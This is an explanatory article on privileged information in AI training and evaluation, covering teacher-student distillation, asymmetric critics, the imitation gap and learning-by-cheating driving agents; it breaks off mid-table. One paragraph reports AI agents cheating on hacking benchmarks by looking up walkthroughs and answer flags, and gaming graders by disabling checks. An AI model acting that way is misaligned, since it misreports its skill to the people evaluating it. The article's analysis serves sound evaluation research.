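# Privileged Information in AI Training and Testing, and What It Does to Measured Skill

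## What privileged information is and where it enters

Privileged information is information that some part of an AI system has in training or testing but that is not available in the setting a claim is about. Engineers often supply it on purpose because an agent (a program that chooses actions) tends to learn faster with it. It also gets into tests by accident. Either way, a score can reflect the information as well as the agent's skill. Predicting what the agent will do in deployment (its intended use, with only the information available there) requires separating the two.

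Engineers who want a four-legged robot to cross a partly wet tiled floor can first train it in a simulator, a program that computes how bodies move and collide. The simulator needs a friction value for the ground under each foot, so it already stores one for every tile, and the engineers can easily pass these values to the robot's controller. *QuadVerse* (2026), a simulation framework for such robots, is slightly less detailed, with one friction coefficient for each slip-prone region of ground. On a real floor, the robot has no friction values and learns that a tile is slippery when its foot slides.

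Lee, Hwangbo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain*, used privileged information to train a robot called ANYmal. In simulation, one controller received friction coefficients, contact forces, the pushes applied to the body and the height of the ground at nine points around each foot, all without noise and directly from the physics engine. A second controller ran on the physical robot and received only readings from joint encoders and an inertial measurement unit, which senses the body's own motion. With this second controller, the robot walked through mud, snow and running water.

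### The basic terms

The *state* is everything about the world at a given moment that affects what happens next, such as the position and speed of each leg and the friction of each tile. An *observation* is what the agent receives at that moment. *Partial observability* means that observations do not reveal the full state, so the agent must remember, infer or look. It is very common. A single camera image does not contain the robot's velocity, as Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025) point out in *To Distill or Decide?*, and objects may hide one another. Delay has a similar effect. *Can Hindsight Critics Guide Delayed Actors?* (2026) deals with agents that receive a complete but slightly outdated description of the world.

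A *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, by which an agent turns its observations into actions. *Informed Asymmetric Actor-Critic* (Ebi, Lambrechts and colleagues, 2025) writes it as π(a | h), the probability of action a given the history h of observations and actions so far. The *reward* is a number that scores what happened; for ANYmal, it was higher the faster the robot advanced in the commanded direction. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy by trial and error to raise the expected total reward. The paper writes the reward as R(s, a), a function of the true state s, while the policy has only h, so even the textbook set-up gives one part of the training process more information than the agent has.

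A *teacher* is a policy with privileged information, and a *student* is a policy without that information, trained to match the teacher. Training one model to reproduce another's outputs is called *distillation*. Song and colleagues describe the teacher as a policy allowed to "cheat" by seeing the underlying state, and contrast it with an executable policy, which uses only the observable history. Some of the teacher's behaviour may depend on information the student cannot recover, and researchers call that part the *imitation gap*.

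A *critic* is a network that estimates future reward and is used only in training. The learning algorithm compares the actual outcome with the critic's estimate and raises the probability of actions that did better than expected. A critic is *asymmetric* if it receives more information than the policy does.

The *sim-to-real gap* is the difference between an agent's performance in a simulator and in the physical world. It overlaps with the problem of missing information but is separate from it. A robot with the same sensors in both places can still fall on real mud because simulators, as Lee and colleagues note, represent soft and crumbling ground poorly.

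With language models, the important boundary is usually the *harness*, the software around the model that controls what it sees, which tools it has and what it remembers. *Leakage* is unintended access to information, often the answer, that would not be available in real use. An *ablation* is a repeat of an experiment without a particular component or information source, done to find out how much it contributed.

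### Five places where extra information can enter

Privileged information can enter through **the teacher's input**, as the friction numbers did in the ANYmal work. More recently, *PriPG-RL* (Amiri, Amiri and colleagues, 2026) replaced the learned teacher with a planning algorithm, which used privileged state information to guide a policy that saw only a reduced version of the state. The policy then ran alone on a physical four-legged robot. When the student is tested, the teacher's influence remains in the student's weights, but the teacher no longer supplies facts about the floor. A score for the teacher itself does rely on privileged information, so it describes an agent that nobody can deploy.

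**The critic's input.** The critic is also absent from the test, but it can have a very large effect on the finished policy. *Privileged Critic Training Enables Sensor-Free Thruster Fault Adaptation in End-to-End RL* (2026) compared two policies of the same simple design, without memory, on a vehicle with failing thrusters. The policy trained with an ordinary critic scored 4.8%, while the one trained with a critic that received the true state of the thrusters scored 66.4%. This is a real gain in the policy's skill, because the policy never received the fault information in training or in the test.

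Ebi and colleagues prove that giving the critic extra information need not pull the policy toward behaviour that requires that information. If the critic receives the history h and an extra signal i that depends on the state, its exact value estimates, averaged over the values i could take given h, equal those of a critic that receives only h. The expected direction of learning is therefore unchanged. The proof requires the critic to receive the history, because a critic given only the state is, in general, ill-defined under partial observability.

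The extra signal can come from outside a simulator. *Real-World Reinforcement Learning of Active Perception Behaviors* (2025) allows additional physical sensors that feed the critic during training but are unavailable to the deployed policy. Besides teachers and critics, *Reinformed Dreamer* (2026) lists learned representations and world models (networks that predict how the environment will respond) as training aids. In *PIGDreamer* (2025), a privileged world model runs beside an ordinary one during training, and only the ordinary one is used in deployment. A reader interpreting a score should treat these aids like the critic.

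**The reward or the grader.** A reward computed from the full state is needed only during training, unless the policy takes it as an input. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* (2026) considers agents that balance several goals by using a running total of the reward earned on each as an input. That total is privileged information, and an agent loses this part of its input if it is deployed where nobody computes rewards.

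A grader, by contrast, is used during scoring and usually knows the answer. This is normal, because giving an examiner the answer key does not raise anyone's mark. In the benchmark from *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), a doctor or an AI system starts with a two- or three-sentence case summary and must ask for everything else. One language model, the Gatekeeper, has the whole case file, including the final diagnosis, and releases findings on request. Another, the Judge, marks the final answer with access to the same file.

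The answer can leak from the grader's side to the agent's. In pilot studies, the Gatekeeper replied "Not Available" when someone ordered a test that the published case did not mention, so the diagnostician could infer that the line of inquiry was wrong. Nori and colleagues switched to invented but consistent results, then had physicians search 508 Gatekeeper replies for leaks. The physicians flagged eight as potentially problematic but, after discussion, judged that none had given away the diagnosis.

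Privileged information can enter through **the agent's own input during the test**, where the agent can use it while being scored. It may be an intended input, such as a friction map left switched on or game data supplied by a harness, or it may be leakage. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, a post from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, Hamin and Edelman use the term "solution contamination" for access to information that improperly reveals a task's solution. On Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, they found models searching the internet for walkthroughs and for the secret strings that prove success. Such cheating produced the solution in at least 0.3% of logs. They distinguish this from "grader gaming", in which the agent exploits a flaw in the scoring. An agent can do that without knowing the answer, for example by disabling a check so that a program passes.

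Whether an input is privileged depends on the claim the test is meant to support. Web search is an ordinary tool for an assistant that will have it when deployed. But it makes the result meaningless if the test is supposed to measure what a model remembers about history, an example from *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026).

The conditions given to the human comparison group don't affect the agent's score, but they change the human score it is compared with. Nori and colleagues recruited 21 physicians, with a median of 12 years' experience, and told them not to use search engines, language models or other online medical sources. The physicians averaged 19.9%. The ban was reasonable because the cases came from a medical journal and a search could have turned up the published answer, but doctors do look things up at work.

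### The size of the distortion

The distortion due to one channel of information is a difference between two scores:

distortion = score with the channel − score with deployment information only

Suppose a robot crosses 90 of 100 wet floors when it receives the friction of every tile, and 60 when it has only its body sensors. The distortion is 30 points. Now suppose the engineers instead give the friction numbers to a teacher during training, and the student crosses 75 floors with body sensors alone. The student doesn't receive the friction numbers during the test, so the distortion is zero, even if a robot trained without a teacher would have crossed only 40. The 35-point difference is a benefit of training that the robot keeps in deployment.

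The difference can also be zero with the channel open, if the agent doesn't use what it receives, or negative, if the extra input confuses it. "Without the channel" is ambiguous because it can mean cutting the input from a finished agent or training a new agent that never had it, and the two may score differently.

When an AI system is compared with people, the margin between them should be corrected for differences in access to information. Microsoft published new results from its diagnosis system in October 2026. The Korean journalist Park Jeong-min (2026) reports in *의사보다 낫네* ("Better than a doctor") that the system reached 83%, against 22% for doctors without reference material and 36% for doctors with textbooks and web search. Letting the doctors look things up reduces the system's lead from 61 points to 47, so the restriction on the doctors accounted for 14 points of the original lead.

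### Three claims from one score

The most modest claim is that a system succeeded under particular conditions. Privileged information does not make this claim false if it states those conditions. Burnell and colleagues favour testing the whole system, including its built-in tools, because that is what people will use. They admit the awkward consequence that a model's measured intelligence then depends on its harness, as though a person became more intelligent when handed a calculator.

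The claim that the system will succeed in deployment is stronger, and supporting it requires removing the distortion. Even then, the test may differ from deployment in other ways. The 2025 version of the diagnosis benchmark contained no healthy patients, so Nori and colleagues could not measure how often their system would diagnose disease in healthy people. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) similarly notes that the October results came from a simulation and did not establish patient outcomes. According to Park, Microsoft has begun a study with actual patients at a Boston hospital.

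The claim that the system is better than people requires a fair comparison, which can mean different things. Burnell and colleagues ask for the same instructions, response format and tools on both sides. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), a test of whether language models can build other AI agents, came close to this. Its two human participants could question the same simulated business user as the agent and had a soft limit of four hours. They could also use an AI coding assistant, but not the benchmark's own files. The agent trailed the stronger human attempt on most tasks. Another approach is to give each side what it would have at work, which for doctors means reference books and colleagues. Park relays a similar objection from the news site TechCrunch, which noted that the comparison doctors were internists and general practitioners, whereas in hospitals specialists or teams handle cases this hard.

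Neither standard is wrong, but they answer different questions, and a score alone does not show which one the testers used. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, therefore asks developers to state any important difference between the AI test and the human one, such as internet access. *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (2025) cites an older distinction, from the psychologist Chaz Firestone, between performance, which a test records, and competence, the underlying ability. If people and machines take a test under different conditions, a gap in performance may not reflect a gap in competence.

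The claim about people can also be true when the claim about deployment is false, or the reverse. A system might beat doctors in a perfectly matched simulation and still do badly on a ward, and a robot clumsier than any person may be worth using in a collapsed building.

### Why training aids and leaks raise the same question

Using a deliberate teacher is a respectable method and an accidental leak is a mistake, but both raise the question of how much of a system's success remains when it loses a piece of information it had. Suppose someone builds a program to predict whether a train will be late and leaves a column for "minutes late" in the data. The program will score almost perfectly on past records but be useless for a train that hasn't arrived yet, because that column is still empty. The simulated robot that reads friction from memory also depends on information it won't have in use.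 Its engineers know this, so they train a student without the friction numbers and test the student. Nobody takes the equivalent step with a leak, because nobody knows there is anything to remove.

How much skill remains without the privileged information depends on how much of the task the information replaced. A robot that is told the friction of a tile still has to place its feet and keep its balance, and much of that skill may carry over to a floor whose friction it can only sense through contact. An agent that has found the published answer to a hacking exercise may have completed it without doing any of the hacking.

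## What extra information can and cannot pass to a learner

The term "privileged information" comes from the theory of classification, in which a learner predicts labels and takes no actions. In *A new learning paradigm*, Vapnik and Vashist (2009) observed that human teachers give explanations, comments and comparisons, while the standard theory of machine learning gave teachers no important role. They proposed giving this extra material to the learning algorithm during training but not afterwards.

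Vapnik and Izmailov (2015), in *Learning Using Privileged Information*, illustrate the scheme with an example from surgery. A hospital wants to predict before an operation how the patient will be three weeks after it. Each training example is a triple (x, x*, y), where x is what the doctors know beforehand, x* is the record of complications during the operation and symptoms in the following weeks, and y is the outcome. The finished rule must use x alone, because a new patient has no such record yet. The record can help in training by showing which past cases are poor guides. If a healthy patient died through a freak accident in the operating theatre, a rule that uses only x should not be adjusted to fit that death.

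### Learning the same rule from fewer examples

Vapnik's algorithm for using x*, SVM+, extends the support vector machine (SVM). An SVM separates two classes with a flat boundary and makes the margin on either side as wide as possible. Real classes overlap, so the SVM gives each example a *slack*, the amount by which it may fall short of the margin, which is large for hard examples. The SVM therefore has to estimate the boundary's N coefficients and n slacks, a total of N + n numbers, from only n examples.

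Vapnik and Izmailov suspect that these extra numbers explain why learning is so much slower when classes overlap. With overlap, the bound on the error approaches its limit at a rate of n^(−1/2), compared with 1/n when the boundary separates the training data perfectly. At the fast rate, 320 examples give about the same bound as 100,000 at the slow one. To support their guess, they imagine an oracle that supplies the slacks of the best rule as x*. The learner then has only the N coefficients to estimate, and it learns at the fast rate.

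No real teacher knows the slacks, so SVM+ models them as a function of x* and fits that function together with the boundary. If the function is simple, the algorithm estimates a few numbers instead of n separate slacks. But it must learn the function from data, and in standard situations it does so at the slow rate. The rate improves only if x* is well chosen, and Vapnik and Izmailov admit they are guessing that a good teacher can find such an x*.

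Pechyony and Vapnik (2010), in *On the Theory of Learnining with Privileged Information*, extended the idea beyond SVMs with an algorithm called Privileged ERM. (ERM, empirical risk minimisation, means choosing the rule with the lowest loss on the training data.) They outlined conditions under which it would learn much faster, but part of the theory was wrong. Sharoni and Sabato (2023), in *On the Capacity Limits of Privileged ERM*, studied a version in which a function of x* marks the training examples that the classifier should ignore. How much data such a method needs depends on its VC dimension, the largest number of examples that a family of rules can label in every possible way. Pechyony and Vapnik claimed that combining the family of classifiers with the family of functions of x* gives a VC dimension equal to the sum of the two families' dimensions. Sharoni and Sabato constructed two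 families of dimension d whose combination has dimension 3d rather than 2d, and traced the mistake to quantifiers in the wrong order.

Under the corrected analysis, worst-case guarantees for Privileged ERM can improve on those for ordinary learning only if the family of functions on x* is about as simple as the family on x, or simpler. This rules out better guarantees for some of the most natural uses, such as using high-resolution images to train a classifier that will receive low-resolution ones. Gains on particular data sets are still possible.

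*Unifying Distillation and Privileged Information* (Lopez-Paz, Bottou and colleagues, 2015) combines learning from privileged information with distillation, which Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues had proposed for compressing large models into smaller ones. In *generalized distillation*, engineers first train a teacher to predict y from x*, then use it to compute soft labels for the training examples, which are probabilities such as "70% cancer" instead of just "cancer". They then train a student on x, with a loss that gives weight 1 − λ to the true labels and λ to the soft ones. This method is the same as Hinton's distillation when x* equals x and the student is much smaller than the teacher, and the same as Vapnik's scheme when x* is a richer description and the teacher comes from a simple family of models.

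Suppose the input x is a biopsy image and the privileged information x* is a specialist's written report. Predicting the report from the image is probably harder than classifying the image, so the student does not attempt it and learns only from the teacher's classifications. Assuming particular learning rates for teacher and student, Lopez-Paz and colleagues show that a teacher with access to x* helps if it comes from a simple family of functions, approximates the truth better than the student's family can, and is easier to learn from than the raw labels. They believe the last condition usually holds, since a soft label contains more information than a hard one, but they do not prove it.

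All of these results concern the speed of learning. The best rule for predicting y from x is the same whether or not x* exists, so privileged information can help a classifier learn that rule from fewer examples but cannot help it improve on the rule. Copying a teacher's probabilities is also fairly safe. If the teacher sees both x and x* and its probabilities are accurate, their average over the values x* might take given x is exactly the right probability of y given x. Actions do not have this property, because an average of good actions can be a bad policy.

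### The imitation gap

Let s be the hidden state and o all the information available to the student, including its history if it has a memory. The teacher's policy is π_T(a | s, o) and the student's is q(a | o). Engineers commonly train the student with log loss. When the teacher takes action a, the loss is −log q(a | o), which is small if the student gave that action a high probability.

Fix one value of o, and average the teacher's action probabilities over all the states that look like o to the student:

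p(a | o) = Σₛ P(s | o) π_T(a | s, o)

The expected loss at o is then

−Σₐ p(a | o) log q(a | o) = H(p) + KL(p ‖ q)

Here H(p) is the entropy of the averaged actions, which measures how unpredictable they are. KL(p ‖ q), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures the mismatch between p and q. It is never negative and is zero only when the two are equal. Training the student can change only this mismatch, so the loss is lowest at q = p, where the student reproduces the teacher's actions averaged over look-alike states. Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020) prove this result, which they call "policy averaging", in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*. They call the difference between this student and its teacher the imitation gap.

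The loss that remains, averaged over observations, is

H(A | O) = H(A | S, O) + I(A ; S | O)

The term H(A | S, O) is the teacher's own randomness, which even a student with full access to the state could not predict. The term I(A ; S | O) is the mutual information between the teacher's action and the hidden state, given the observation. It measures how many bits about the state the teacher's action reveals to someone who already has o. If the teacher never acts at random, this term is all of the remaining loss. It is zero exactly when the teacher's action, given o, does not depend on s. *RAIL* (Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork, 2026) states the corresponding condition as conditional independence.

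### A prize behind one of two doors

A prize worth 1 is behind the left door with probability 0.6 and behind the right door otherwise. The agent may open one door, and it may first look behind the doors for a penalty of 0.1.

A teacher that knows where the prize is opens the correct door every time and scores 1.00. It never looks first, because looking would lower its score by 0.1 and give it no new information. In every game the student sees two closed doors, and the teacher opens the left one in 60% of games and the right one in 40%. Trained with log loss, the student learns to choose at the same rates, independently of where the prize is. Its success rate is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52, whereas always opening the left door would score 0.60 and looking first would score 0.90. The mutual information between the teacher's choice and the prize's location is the entropy of a 60:40 choice,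 0.97 bits, and no student without the teacher's knowledge can get its average loss below that.

The loss is also a poor guide to which student is better:

| Student's first move | Average score | Log loss against the teacher (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Left 60%, right 40% | 0.52 | 0.97 |
| Left 95%, right 5% | 0.59 | 1.77 |
| Look 99%, otherwise left or right at 60:40 | 0.90 | 7.61 |

Ranking the students from best to worst by loss gives the exact reverse of ranking them by score. The student that looks has by far the highest loss because the teacher never looks. Making the imitator always take its most probable action would raise its score to 0.60, but it would still never look.

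Imitation can even be worse than doing nothing. In Poisoned Doors, a task from Weihs and colleagues, a door with a code lock hides a reward of 1. One of the other doors, chosen at random, hides a reward of 2, and the rest each hide a penalty of 2. The teacher knows which door hides the reward of 2 and opens it. An imitator without that knowledge picks among the unlocked doors at random. With three unlocked doors, its average reward is −0.67. It should learn the code instead, but it can't learn that from the teacher, who never uses the lock.

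### Why more data does not help

With more demonstrations, the student estimates the teacher's averaged behaviour more accurately. In the two-door game, a student that goes left with probability p scores 0.4 + 0.2p. More data brings p closer to the teacher's average of 0.6 and the score closer to 0.52. A student with little data might by chance overestimate that average and score slightly higher.

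In dataset aggregation, or DAgger, the student acts, the teacher labels each situation the student reaches with the action the teacher would take there, and the engineers retrain the student on the enlarged data. This corrects a weakness of plain imitation, in which a small mistake takes the student into situations that the demonstrations never covered. But the teacher already knows where the prize is, so it still labels the situation in front of two closed doors as "left" or "right", and never as "look". If the student looks by accident, the teacher's next label usefully teaches it to open the door with the prize.

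Mammadov and colleagues tested both methods in simulated tasks where the teacher sees more than the student. In Corners, an agent starts in the middle of a grid and must reach one of the four corners, but only the teacher knows which one. Plain imitation succeeded in 24% of runs and DAgger in 38%. In TunnelVision, the agent crosses a grid full of obstacles. The teacher sees all the neighbouring cells, while the student sees only the three in front of it and must turn to see more. DAgger raised success from 12% to 15%. In CollectHealth, a three-dimensional navigation task, it raised success from 28% to 84%, so drift evidently caused much of that student's trouble. When teacher and student had the same information, every method compared matched or approached the teacher, which is good evidence that the missing information caused the failures.

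### When the hidden state can be inferred

Transfer works when the student can infer enough of the hidden state from its history to predict the teacher's action. A walking robot can infer friction, as a later section describes, because its feet slide on a slippery floor. In the two-door game, the history contains no information about where the prize is until the agent looks. The student collects its history while behaving like its teacher, so a longer memory doesn't help if that behaviour never produces the clue. A language model faces a similar difficulty when it imitates a teacher that has been given a written solution.

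When a learner can infer the hidden state from what it observes, access to that state during training can greatly reduce the number of samples it needs. Song and colleagues describe earlier results for environments in which the last L observations and actions are enough to identify the state. Without access to the state in training, a learner that can choose among A actions may need on the order of A^L samples in the worst case, which is a million for ten actions and L = 6. With access, the number of samples grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

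### Mixing imitation with reward

An agent can learn from rewards what its teacher never demonstrates. The simplest way to combine rewards with imitation is to imitate the teacher first and then continue with reinforcement learning. This often works, but in Poisoned Doors it does worse than reinforcement learning alone, because the agent has to unlearn opening unlocked doors and then find a long code by chance.

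Weihs and colleagues' method, ADVISOR, sets the balance between imitation and reward separately for each situation. It trains an auxiliary policy purely by imitation, from the student's observations, and measures the divergence d between that policy and the teacher. The imitation loss then has weight w = exp(−αd) and the reinforcement-learning loss has weight 1 − w, where α is a setting the engineers choose. The student therefore learns mostly by imitation where the auxiliary policy can predict the teacher, and mostly from reward where it can't.

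At the two closed doors, the auxiliary policy would learn the 60:40 split. The weight on imitation is then 0.6^α when the prize is on the left and 0.4^α when it is on the right. With α = 4, these weights are 0.13 and 0.03, so the student learns mostly from reward and has a chance to discover that it can look first. After a look, the auxiliary policy can predict the teacher perfectly, so the weight rises to 1 and the student copies the teacher.

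On Poisoned Doors, ADVISOR scored 1, the best possible without knowing which door is safe. Reinforcement learning alone scored 0, imitation alone scored −0.59, and the usual combinations of the two scored −0.17. Weihs and colleagues designed that task to expose the imitation gap, so their results on standard navigation tasks are more informative about ordinary use. When the agent had to reach given coordinates in a simulated building, ADVISOR succeeded in 88.2% of runs, compared with 79.0% for reinforcement learning and 76.7% for imitation. When the agent had to find a kind of object, the teacher helped mainly early in training. ADVISOR led reinforcement learning by 22.7% to 11.1% after a tenth of the training, but trailed it by 29.9% to 31.6% at the end.

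### Restricting the teacher

Another remedy is to change the teacher. Weihs and colleagues trained students with a limited range of sight in a grid world and varied how far their teachers could see. Teachers with the same range as the student produced nearly optimal students, while teachers that could see only slightly further produced much worse ones. However, the largest differences in range did not always produce the worst students.

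Engineers who know what the student can recover can remove everything else from the teacher's input. RAIL, the method of Mammadov and colleagues, learns what to remove. It trains two networks, called encoders, one to turn the teacher's observations into vectors and one to do the same for the student's. A contrastive loss pulls together the two vectors for the same moment and pushes apart vectors from different moments, so the vectors retain mainly what both observations contain. An added alignment loss brings each pair closer, because a policy can react strongly to small differences in its input. The teacher learns by reinforcement learning with only these vectors as input. In deployment, the student runs the same policy on vectors from its own encoder.

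The reward must not influence the encoders. When it did, the teacher's vectors again contained information that only the teacher had, and the student's success in Corners dropped from 100% to 28%. When the reward was kept from influencing the encoders, a separate network predicting the target corner from the teacher's vectors was right 25.4% of the time, about the same as guessing among four corners. It predicted the agent's own position perfectly.

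The students' results, with the reward-based alternatives for comparison, were:

| Training method | Corners | TunnelVision | CollectHealth | QuarterCheetah (total reward) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, no teacher | 100% | 100% | 78% | 1,824 |
| Reinforcement learning plus a soft imitation term | 28% | 0% | 8% | −308 |
| Teacher penalised for actions the student cannot match | 37% | 74% | 49% | 721 |
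| RAIL | 100% | 100% | 98% | 2,510 |

QuarterCheetah is a simulated control task in which the student works from partly masked images. The second row shows the risk of adding imitation to reward when the student cannot match its teacher. In all four tasks, students with a badly matched teacher did worse than students with no teacher. RAIL clearly outperformed plain reinforcement learning only in the two tasks with complex observations, because the grid tasks were easy enough to learn without help.

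If engineers restricted the teacher in the two-door game in this way, it would no longer know where the prize was and would have to learn to look. It would score 0.90 instead of the informed teacher's 1.00, but its student could also score 0.90. The teacher's score would then predict the student's fairly well. In Mammadov and colleagues' experiments, RAIL's teachers and students differed by at most one percentage point on the three tasks with success rates.

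The method needs paired observations of the same moment, which are easy to get in a simulator. Mammadov and colleagues offer no formal guarantee that the student can reproduce everything the teacher does. The basic formulation also encodes one observation at a time, so the encoders may discard facts that a student with a memory could have recovered, unless the engineers build past observations into the student's input.

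### What the critic should see

An asymmetric critic avoids the imitation gap because the policy learns from reward instead of copying a teacher. However, *Unbiased Asymmetric Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (Baisero and Amato, 2021) showed that a critic that sees the state but not the agent's history can be biased and mislead the policy, and that adding the history removes the bias.

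The two-door game shows how. A common learning signal for an action is the reward it brings, plus the critic's estimate of future reward after the action, minus the estimate before it. Take the state to be the position of the prize, which looking does not change. A critic that sees only the state then gives the same estimate V before and after a look, and the signal for looking is

−0.1 + V − V = −0.1

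The critic assigns the same value to an agent that knows where the prize is and one that does not. Its estimate therefore includes the penalty for looking but not the benefit, and the policy learns never to look.

Now suppose the critic sees both history and state. The initial policy almost never looks and guesses left 60% of the time and right 40%, but it opens the correct door if it has looked. When the prize is on the left, the critic's estimate is 0.6 before a look and 1 after it, so the signal for looking is −0.1 + 1 − 0.6 = 0.3. When the prize is on the right, the estimate before a look is 0.4, so the signal is −0.1 + 1 − 0.4 = 0.5. The average signal is 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.38, which equals the difference between the average return from looking first (0.90) and from guessing (0.52).

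Baisero and Amato prove the general version. Predicting future reward requires both the history, which determines how the agent will behave, and the state, which determines how the world will respond. As with the extra signals discussed earlier, the exact value given both, V(h, s), averages to V(h), the value that the policy-gradient method requires. The value given only the state, V(s), does not in general average to V(h). Two histories can leave the agent with the same beliefs about the state and still lead it to act differently. Their true values then differ, but a critic given only the state assigns both the same average.

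A more fundamental problem is that computing V(s) requires averaging over all the histories that could have led to s, and there is no fixed probability distribution over histories of every possible length. In practice, the critic's target therefore keeps changing with the latest batch of training data. Baisero and Amato note that a critic given only the state is still unbiased if a single observation contains the whole state and the policy uses only that observation. They say this was effectively true in a well-known robotics study, where the camera had an unobstructed view of the workspace.

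The experiments compared critics that saw the history, the state or both on eight navigation tasks that require memory, with 20 runs for each setting. In Heaven-Hell, the agent comes to a fork with a reward on one side and a penalty on the other, and can learn which side has the reward by first visiting a priest elsewhere on the map. Only agents whose critic saw both history and state learned to solve the two versions of this task. Agents trained with a state-only critic did well in one of the eight tasks. In the others, they failed, settled on worse behaviour or, in one case, learned the task before their performance collapsed. Agents trained with a history-only critic matched those with the combined critic in three tasks and did worse in the rest.

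Baisero and Amato conjecture that the state helps, even though V(h) is already the right quantity, because it is a ready-made summary of the history, which saves the critic from learning its own. If so, any state drawn at random from those consistent with the history would work as well as the true one, and an asymmetric critic makes learning easier without passing any hidden facts to the policy. Similarly, Ebi and colleagues found that well-chosen partial signals matched or outperformed the full state as input to the critic in their tests, so more privileged information was not always better. They propose checking before training how strongly a candidate signal is related to the part of future reward that the critic does not yet predict, and checking after training whether the signal improved the critic's predictions.

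### When distillation beats reinforcement learning

A team with a simulator must choose between distilling an informed teacher and training a policy by reinforcement learning without privileged information. Distillation is usually faster. Song and colleagues found that whether it also gives the better policy depends largely on how randomly the environment changes.

They analyse an environment in which each observation identifies the state with probability 1 − δ and may be misleading otherwise. If the state changes deterministically, clues accumulate, because knowledge of the state at one moment carries over to the next. For a student that remembers L observations, in an environment with S states and H steps, the shortfall from the best possible policy is then at most about

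δ + 2H√S (8δ)^(L/2)

up to a constant factor on the first term. With δ = 0.01, each additional remembered observation multiplies the second term by about 0.28, so a short memory goes a long way. The first term remains because the student has had little evidence in its opening steps.

Random changes can destroy what the student has learned about the state. In the extreme case, the state is reshuffled at every step, so past observations do not help identify the current state. However long its memory, the student then misidentifies the state with a probability of about δ at each step, and its mistakes add up to about δH over a run of H steps. Song and colleagues prove that in some environments no student can follow the teacher more closely than this. This bound applies to how well the student matches the teacher's behaviour, and a mismatch does not always reduce reward. Reinforcement learning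 looks for the best policy given the observations instead of matching a teacher. In this kind of environment, a longer memory provably reduces its error, although the computing time grows exponentially with the memory length L.

Their experiments used a simulated walker, dog and humanoid, with policies that usually saw the last three observations. Without added randomness, DAgger gave the best final performance on all three and took less time than reinforcement learning. Plain imitation from a fixed set of demonstrations did about as well on the walker, the easiest of the three, but not on the dog or the humanoid. The researchers then added random noise to the motor commands of the dog and the humanoid. As the noise increased, reinforcement learning generally improved relative to distillation, and it performed better at the higher noise levels. Giving the policies more past observations sometimes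 helped reinforcement learning but did not help distillation.

This fits the theory, though not perfectly. The researchers estimated how much of the relevant history a short memory captures, which should indicate how well reinforcement learning will do. By that measure the dog was the hardest task, yet reinforcement learning came closer to the best performance on it than on the other two. The amount of randomness is therefore a useful guide to choosing a method, but it cannot replace trying both.

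Song and colleagues also found that students in an environment with motor noise of 0.2 (the standard deviation of the noise added to each command) learned more from teachers trained under heavier noise than from teachers trained at 0.2. The improvement was substantial for the humanoid and modest for the dog. A teacher that has practised with unreliable motors tends to act similarly in similar states, so confusing two such states harms the student's performance less. The benefit disappeared when the student's environment had no noise and the student could identify the state almost perfectly.

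## Driving: a camera-based student taught by an expert that sees the full simulator state

Researchers often train and test self-driving software in CARLA, a simulator that *Attacks and Faults Injection in Self-Driving Agents on the Carla Simulator* (2022) describes as an open-source layer over the Unreal game engine. CARLA supplies streets, buildings, traffic, pedestrians and road signs. A program can read the exact position and speed of every car directly from the simulator, while a car on a real road has to estimate them from its sensors.

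In *Learning by cheating*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2019) first trained a teacher to drive using a perfect overhead map based on the simulator's exact values. The teacher then trained a student that had only a forward-facing camera, the car's speed and a navigation command. This method became so common in CARLA research that people now call it by the paper's title.

### A teacher that can label any situation

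The teacher itself learned by imitating a hand-written autopilot that relies on the simulator's internal data. Chen and colleagues recorded about four hours of the autopilot's driving. For each of the 157,000 frames, they drew a map of a 64-metre square, with separate layers for the road, lane boundaries, vehicles, pedestrians and traffic lights of each colour. The teacher uses this map, the car's speed and a command ("follow lane", "turn left", "turn right" or "go straight") to predict waypoints, the next few positions the car should pass through. A simple controller converts the waypoints into steering, throttle and braking.

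The student predicts waypoints from the camera image instead. Its training minimises

E ‖ T(f(I, v)) − f\*(M, v) ‖₁

where f is the student, f\* is the teacher, I and M are the image and map of the same moment, v is the car's speed, and T projects the student's waypoints from the image onto the ground. The loss is the average absolute difference between the two sets of waypoints.

Two rounds of imitation are easier than one because the teacher only has to learn how to act. The map already gives it the information that the student must extract from camera images. Once trained, the teacher can also label situations missing from the recordings, which contain only the autopilot's nearly perfect driving. It computes waypoints for any map, so it can supply them even when the student has drifted towards the pavement. Chen and colleagues prepared it for such moments by slightly rotating and shifting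 the training maps and moving the correct waypoints to match, which is easy with a map and much harder with a photograph.

A recording also contains only one choice at each junction. The teacher has a separate output for each of the four commands, such as turning left or right, so the student can learn from a single frame where to go under each one. Chen and colleagues call this "white-box" supervision.

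They measured what each kind of label contributed, in a town and weather that the student had not met in training:

| How the camera student learned | Routes completed |
|---|---|
| Directly from the autopilot | 20% |
| From the teacher, on recorded trips, one command per frame | 16% |
| The same, plus labels for situations the student reached itself | 64% |
| From the teacher, on recorded trips, all commands | 96% |
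| All commands and the student's own situations | 100% |

A teacher with a perfect map did not help when it only relabelled the recorded trips. The improvement came from having it label more situations and more commands. The 20% baseline is also unusually weak, because it lacked the artificial steering errors that earlier direct methods added to their training data. The best of those methods, CILRS, completed 92% of the same routes. On NoCrash, a harder benchmark in which a serious collision counts as failure, the student's success rate in dense traffic and new weather was 85%, compared with 67% for CILRS.

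Chen and colleagues also tried the more obvious approach of training one network to predict the map from the camera image and another to drive from the predicted map. That system completed at most 62% of routes in the new town and weather. The predicted maps looked good on recorded data but went wrong in slightly unfamiliar views, and the driving network then failed.

### How close the student came to its teacher

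On a newer version of CARLA, Chen and colleagues ran all three drivers through NoCrash in the new town:

| Weather | Traffic | Student | Teacher | Autopilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | None | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Familiar | Regular | 94% | 95% | 99% |
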